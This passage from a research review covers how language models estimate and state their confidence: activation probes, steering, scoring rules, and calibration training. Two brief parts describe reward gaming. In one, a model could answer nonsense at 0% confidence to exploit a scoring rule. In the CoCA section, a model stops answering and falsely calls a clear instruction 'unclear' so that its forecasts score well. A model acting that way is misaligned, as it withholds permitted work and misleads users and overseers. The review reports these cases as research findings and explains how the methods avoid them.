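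The researchers also compared problem difficulty for models and for people, using competition problems that secondary-school students had attempted. Probes recovered the students' difficulty ranking with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but they recovered the model's own success rates with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. The gap is partly noise, because gpt-oss-20b's success rates came from just five runs per problem, but the correlation was still only 0.64 for the other models, which had 50 runs. Still, the probes predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did, so they were not just measuring how hard the problems were for people.

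A probe's score can also serve as a probability, but it may be poorly calibrated on new subjects. According to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe fitted to reasoning models' responses to trivia stayed well calibrated on three other sets of factual questions. On mathematics, it still ranked the responses usefully, but its probabilities were wrong. On questions about future events, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts stated with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time.

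### When a model works out its stated confidence

These probes show what information a model's activations contain, but not how the model arrives at the number it writes. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested two hypotheses in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* The first is that the model works out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer. The second is that it evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result in its activations and retrieves it when asked.

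The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and a prompt containing a trivia question, the model's answer from an earlier run, a line break, and a request to choose one of ten confidence classes. At each token, the model can use only that token and earlier ones, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If those activations influence the rating, the model must have evaluated the answer before reaching the request. The researchers changed the activations in five ways and used the token just after the line break as a control.

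| Intervention | Effect at the line break | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Add the difference between typical high-confidence and low-confidence activations, or subtract it | Stated confidence rises or falls | No effect at the next token |
| Erase the answer's content, then restore the original activations at one token | About 24% of the lost confidence returns | None returns at the next token |
| Replace the activations with an average | Ratings partly disrupted | No effect at the next token |
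| Insert activations from a question with low stated confidence | Confidence falls, though the question and answer are unchanged | No such fall when both questions have high confidence |
| Stop the last token of the prompt from using information from the line break | About 21% of ratings change | About 10% change when the researchers block the next token instead |

In the last experiment, the researchers also stopped the final token from using information directly from the question and answer. This changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than the control did, which is strong evidence against the first hypothesis. The first experiment also supports storage, because changes at the line break had the most effect in earlier layers (21 to 25 of the model's 62) than changes at the last token of the prompt (30 to 35).

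Most of the effects were partial, and one depended on the prompt. The 21% figure comes from a very short prompt. When the prompt included the full list of classes, blocking the direct link from the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe storage as the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied, not the only one. They found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in a reasoning model, Magistral Small. In Magistral, the end of the written reasoning also contained information about confidence, so replacing the activations at the line break alone did not disrupt the ratings.

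The stored evaluation contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and adding the activations at the line break explained another 38%. The activations just before the answer, which determine its first token, had no detectable influence on the rating. Although stated confidence draws on more information, it was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

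### What a later session can recover

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically while producing it. In their main experiments, however, the model formed its evaluation while reading a finished answer, which the researchers had pasted into the prompt from an earlier run. They argue that reading an answer produces the same activations as writing it, but this holds only if all the preceding text is the same. In the run that produced the answers, the instructions about confidence came before the question.

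The activations that store the model's evaluation disappear when the session ends, whether the model stored it while writing or while reading. A new session that contains the question and answer can evaluate the answer again, as it did in these experiments, but the result may differ from the original. Ratings from the run that produced the answers and the run that read them had a correlation of 0.63, so they shared about 40% of their variance.

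If the new session contains only the question, the model has no earlier answer to evaluate. It can only answer again and evaluate the new answer, or rely on information available before it answers, such as the signal Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found at the end of the question. The same is true when experimenters hide the model's earlier answer from it within a conversation.

### Two directions that hardly overlap

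In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied why models' stated confidence differs from their accuracy. They tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B with two separate prompts. In one, they asked the model to solve a problem and did not mention confidence. In the other, they asked how confident it was that it could solve the problem and told it not to try. They measured each model's success rate over 50 attempts per problem.

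They then fitted one probe to predict the success rate and another to predict stated confidence. Both worked on new problems. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first explained up to 55% of the variation in success rates, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But the two probes' directions were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

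Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a value this low means the two overlapped about as much as they would by chance. Comparing a single pair of directions could still miss some overlap, so Miao and Ungar removed from the activations the ten directions most useful for predicting stated confidence. The success probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. When they removed the probe's own ten directions, it lost nearly all of that power.

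The separation does not by itself explain poor calibration, because a model's activations could still move along both directions together from one problem to the next, and stated confidence would then follow success. Height and weight, for example, lie on perpendicular axes of a graph, yet tall people tend to be heavier. The directions also depended on how the researchers defined them. When they compared average activations for high and low values instead of fitting probes, the similarity under the confidence-only prompt reached +0.26.

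When a third prompt asked for confidence and a solution together, the similarity measured this way fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that a model mistakes the effort of solving a problem for a reason to be confident. However, the prompt asked for the confidence first, and they say they took all activations from the end of the prompt. The model had not yet written any reasoning, so the change must come from the request to do both tasks. This effect could still help explain why Xu and colleagues got better estimates on hard questions when they asked for the estimate and the answers separately.

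### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar used the two directions to correct stated confidence. First, the success probe estimates the model's chance of solving a problem. Then, in a session that asks only for confidence, software adds a multiple of the stated-confidence direction to the model's activations. If the probe's estimate is 40%, the software uses the multiple that produced an average stated confidence of 40% in earlier tests.

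| ECE on mathematics problems | Stated confidence | Stated confidence after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These large improvements show that the stated-confidence direction influences what the model writes. Miao and Ungar conclude that models are poorly calibrated because they fail to read out knowledge they already have. The steering results support this less than they seem to, because the probe supplies the estimate and the software makes the model repeat it. A developer could get the same information by displaying the probe's estimate without steering the model. Yax and colleagues instead trained models to forecast their own accuracy.

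Steering can also improve calibration without any information about individual questions. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which two 3-billion-parameter models were more confident in their own wrong answer than in the correct one. They traced the excess confidence mainly to a few components in the middle and later layers. Adjusting ten of these in Qwen2.5 3B cut its ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 on questions about obscure facts. The adjustment was the same for every question, so lowering stated confidence overall may account for much of the gain.

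### Information the model may not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues could predict both the correctness of an answer and the model's stated confidence from activations at the token after the line break, but altering those activations did not change that confidence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives an example from multi-step problems, where a probe detected a corrupted intermediate step but the model's stated confidence did not reflect it.

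Fitting the probe's weights also adds knowledge that the model may lack. Researchers train the probe on answers labelled right or wrong, and it can learn to recognise hard subjects or suspicious wording. When the activations come from a written answer, the text alone may be enough to predict whether the answer is right. Villuri and colleagues found that ten simple features of the answer's text predicted correctness on new material at least as well as probes did.

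To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Not One Belief* describes an experiment by Kumaran in which steering Gemma models along a stated-confidence direction changed how often they declined to answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues cite a similar result from Ferrando and colleagues, who found directions in small Gemma models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse a question or invent an answer.

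The evidence for the success signals is weaker. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not alter the activations they measured, and Miao and Ungar steered along the stated-confidence direction, not the one that predicts success. Both studies found information that would improve a model's forecasts, but neither tested whether the model uses it.

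## Training models to forecast their own accuracy

Steering changes a model's stated confidence through outside intervention. Researchers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately by scoring that confidence against its results and adjusting its weights to improve the score. The choice of scoring rule matters because some rules reward overconfidence.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

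A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. The Brier score is proper. If a model is right with probability p and states q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when q = p.

The simpler of the two rules that Fang and colleagues tried in REHEARSE fails this test, because training on it would push a model towards 100% confidence whenever its answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

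Their main rule was a version of the logarithmic score, which is proper. Its penalty is −ln(x), where x is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several proper rules as training rewards, testing the models on 965 held-out forecasting questions. Training with any of the rules lowered the Brier score and ECE relative to the untrained model. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score and AUROC, and training on the logarithmic score gave the lowest ECE. The models also generated different amounts of text during training, so the choice of rule may not explain all the differences.

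### Rewarding the answer as well

If training can change a model's answers as well as its confidence, the model can exploit a proper scoring rule. For example, it can get a perfect Brier score by always answering nonsense and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave the model one point for a right answer and subtracted the squared error of its confidence. If the model honestly states the probability p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward.

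When the reward adds a logarithmic confidence score to a point for correctness, a model can earn more by giving an answer it knows is wrong. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about passages, some of which lacked the information needed. After training for correctness alone, the model got 63.0% right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. With the combined reward, it got 62.1% right, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. On six other question sets, the average ECE was 0.21 with the combined reward and 0.46 with training for correctness alone. But the model stated its confidence after answering, so these results don't show whether training improves forecasts.

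### Ten models trained to forecast

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to forecast their own accuracy from the question alone. Their method resembles P(IK), but they were mainly interested in what the models learn from this training.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions on science and medicine, and arithmetic problems such as "What is 48213 * 87?" The models answered without reasoning. The researchers defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. They could read this probability directly, so the training target had none of the noise that comes from estimating accuracy from a limited number of runs.

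They also split the questions by topic, so that a model could not do well just by learning its accuracy on the test topics. The science test, for instance, consisted of computer science, history and philosophy, none of which appeared in the science training set. For arithmetic, they held out multiplication by a one-digit number.

Before training, the models stated their chance of being right as a percentage. These forecasts had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy on the test questions. The researchers then added a small set of trainable weights to each model and a linear probe at its last layer, and trained both to predict accuracy. The average correlation rose to 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset.

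Part of this gain probably comes from replacing a written number with a probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that this replacement helped on factual questions even without any change to the models. Fitting a probe to the original models would have shown how much the additional training contributed.

### Accuracy or consistency

A model's forecast can correlate well with its accuracy because the forecast tracks how consistent the model's answers are. Yax and colleagues measured consistency by how concentrated a model's probabilities are across the answer options. Their measure is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all options are equally likely.

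Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88, whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong. A forecast of accuracy based on consistency would be the same in both cases, and badly wrong in the second.

The trained forecasts mostly behaved like this on topics outside the training data. The table gives the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B when it was trained and tested on different topics within each subject.

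| Qwen3.5-9B | Forecast and accuracy | Forecast and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model's forecasts were far too high for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. They never fell below 25%, the level of chance, although its accuracy often did. This floor makes sense if the probability the model gives each option is also its estimate of the chance that the option is correct. Its expected accuracy is then the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at least 25% for four options. A lower forecast would require evidence that the model's favoured answer was probably wrong, and that evidence should lead it to favour another answer.

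Arithmetic seems to be the exception because its test questions closely resembled the training ones. On science and medicine questions, the arithmetic-trained models' forecasts followed consistency again. Across all the test questions, forecasts tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

The two patterns also appeared at different times. Early in training, forecasts on science and medicine began to follow consistency. Later, forecasts matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the held-out topics. The models had learned which training questions they got wrong, but this didn't help them spot confident errors elsewhere.

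A model's last layer determines its answer probabilities, so the probe might only have been measuring consistency there. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the probe in the middle of the network. The forecasts' correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55 on average, but they still followed consistency. The closer match to accuracy in arithmetic largely disappeared.

When a model's forecasts follow its own consistency, Yax and colleagues call this first-person metacognition, because it uses the model's own state. When the forecasts follow accuracy learned from graded examples, they call it third-person, because an observer could learn from the same examples. They did not test whether another model could forecast the consistency equally well, so they have not shown that the model has privileged access to it.

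The trained system also falls short of a chatbot that can state how likely it is to be right. The probe produces the forecast, and the model never writes it out. The model can no longer answer questions with the added weights in place, so the forecasts are about the original model's accuracy. The results cover only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning.

### ConfTuner and the written number

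*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) directly trains the confidence a model states. The model answers a question and then gives its confidence, for example as a percentage. The training penalty is the average squared error of all the numbers the model could give, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. If the answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.8 and "30" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.67. The penalty is lowest on average when the model always gives the available number closest to its true chance of being right.

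The researchers trained three small models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on four other question sets, covering trivia, school mathematics, yes-or-no reasoning and common misconceptions. The last two columns are averages over those four other sets.

| Before → after training | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
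|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

The gains carried over unevenly to unfamiliar questions. On yes-or-no reasoning, Ministral's AUROC stayed close to chance, at 0.515. The results also depended on the training data. When the researchers trained Llama on school mathematics instead, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231 rather than 0.041.

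These figures are for confidence stated after the answer. When the trained Llama stated its confidence before answering, its average AUROC over all five sets was 0.643, compared with 0.674 when it answered first. The untrained model averaged 0.595 when it stated its confidence before answering. Training therefore improved forecasts too, but the trained model's confidence was a weaker guide to its accuracy when it had no answer to read.

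ConfTuner may mostly teach a model to judge answers in general. ConfTuner also trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, and Llama's ratings had a lower average ECE than GPT-4o's own stated confidence (0.097 against 0.164) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.628 against 0.595).

### Training a number stated before the answer

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write a forecast before answering. Its method, CoCA, compares the forecast with the model's success rate over several runs on the same question. CoCA recalculates this rate during training, so the target changes as the model improves. The training data covered only mathematics. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B, including those of two predictors also trained on mathematics.

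| AUROC | Mathematics | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast, original model | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Stated forecast after CoCA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Smaller outside model, question only | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

In mathematics, the outside model predicted success better than the CoCA-trained model, but it did much worse on the two unfamiliar subjects. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that knowledge of which questions are hard does not extend far beyond the training data. The comparison is imperfect because the probe and the outside model predicted the results of a version trained only for accuracy. With a smaller Qwen model, CoCA also did best in mathematics.

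The researchers also trained a model for accuracy and then rewarded only its forecasts. When asked to simplify a short trigonometric expression, the model stated a confidence of 0.005 and declined to answer because the instruction was "unclear". Its forecasts had become accurate because it no longer tried to answer the questions. CoCA avoids this by rewarding the answer and the forecast together and applying each reward only to its own part of the output.

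Separating the rewards also seems to keep the forecasts informative. When the researchers applied both rewards to the whole output, the AUROC on programming fell from 0.74 to 0.52. *CALIBER* reports a similar failure in a 30-billion-parameter model trained with a simplified version of CoCA that did not separate the rewards. That model stated nearly the same confidence for every question, with an ECE on mathematics of only 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508.

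### Models that rarely try a low number

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Wang and colleagues show why this can leave confidence bunched at a few high values. Training adjusts each number's probability in proportion to how often the model already writes that number. If a model writes "30%" once in a thousand responses, training will barely make it more common, even on questions where 30% would earn the best reward.

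When they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward used by Damani and colleagues, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics sets than on the easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues had found a clear rise in AUROC, perhaps because they started from a model without chatbot training.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, CalibSFT, which fine-tunes the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. Each target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of the particular response, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 runs, right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average over the 50 runs is 60%, the same as the success rate. The training set has equal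 numbers of examples for each target value. Starting reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model improved both calibration and discrimination with all five methods they tried, at similar accuracy.

### The Gemma experiment

A lack of low-confidence examples also spoiled an experiment on Gemma 3 4B. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) set out the method and success criteria in advance. Gemma initially stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.554.

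Cacioli collected ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. He trained Gemma to give its most common answer, followed by a confidence that ranged from 5% if none of the ten were right to 95% if all were. He calls this target self-consistency, but it is a success rate, so a wrong answer repeated ten times gets 5% even though it is perfectly consistent.

The plan excluded every question on which the most common answer was wrong, to avoid teaching Gemma wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets, so Gemma had almost no examples of when to be unsure. After training, its AUROC was 0.509 and its accuracy had fallen from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the rules set in advance, this result meant stopping.

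Cacioli then put the excluded questions back and trained the model again. The AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. In a control with the same answers but shuffled confidence targets, it was 0.501, so the result depended on pairing each question with its own target.

The repaired model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its 5% answers were right 22.3% of the time and its 95% answers 77.1%, each about 17 or 18 points off. Accuracy was again lower, at 49.7%. Including wrong answers can't be the main reason, because accuracy dropped just as much without them. Gemma also gave its confidence after its answer, and a probe on the original model had already separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.837.

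Cacioli describes the training as compressing a ten-answer signal with an AUROC of 0.999 into one written number. But that signal counts correct answers, so calculating it requires the answer key. An AUROC of 0.999 is therefore not an upper limit that a model could reach by comparing its answers with one another.

On multiple-choice exam questions, the repaired model's AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and its accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. Such a large accuracy gain from training on trivia suggests that the new answer format played a part. The shuffled control can't be used to test this because only 66 of its 498 responses contained a readable answer. The repair is good evidence that confidence training needs examples of low confidence, but weak evidence that the method works in general, because it was an unplanned result from one training run on one small model.

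### Training or a record of results

Developers can also improve a model's stated confidence by putting a record of graded answers in its context, as Fang and colleagues did in REHEARSE. Both this method and training need questions with known answers. ConfTuner used 2,000 questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors, but it requires access to the model's weights. A record can be short and doesn't require that access, but it takes up space in the context in every session.

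Training can also change the model's answers. ConfTuner lowered Llama's accuracy on yes-or-no reasoning from 71.1% to 66.8%, and Gemma's accuracy on trivia by more than seven points. As with fine-tuning on behavioural records, researchers have to measure the trained model again to know whether its forecasts are right.

The record in REHEARSE carried over to new subjects mainly because it corrected the overall level of confidence, which takes little knowledge of individual questions. A more specific record can do more than correct that level. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026), a separate system with the same name, had models judge which of two proposed changes to a machine-learning program would improve it more. The models judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if the two judgments agreed.

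| Decisions after at least three successful changes | Pairs with a verdict | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 85% | 56.9% |
| Full history | 80% | 70.8% |
| Summary of the history | 78% | 80.9% |
| Similar past attempts and their results | 77% | 83.5% |

These judgements are about proposals rather than a model's own answers, but they show that a few relevant results can help more than a complete history. The system looks up only earlier attempts on the same program, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to other programs.

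A model can learn from graded results, in its training data or its context, that it is confidently wrong about a certain kind of question. But on questions unlike any of those graded, the models trained by Yax and colleagues mostly forecast their accuracy from the consistency of their answers, which can be just as high for a firm mistake as for a fact the model knows.
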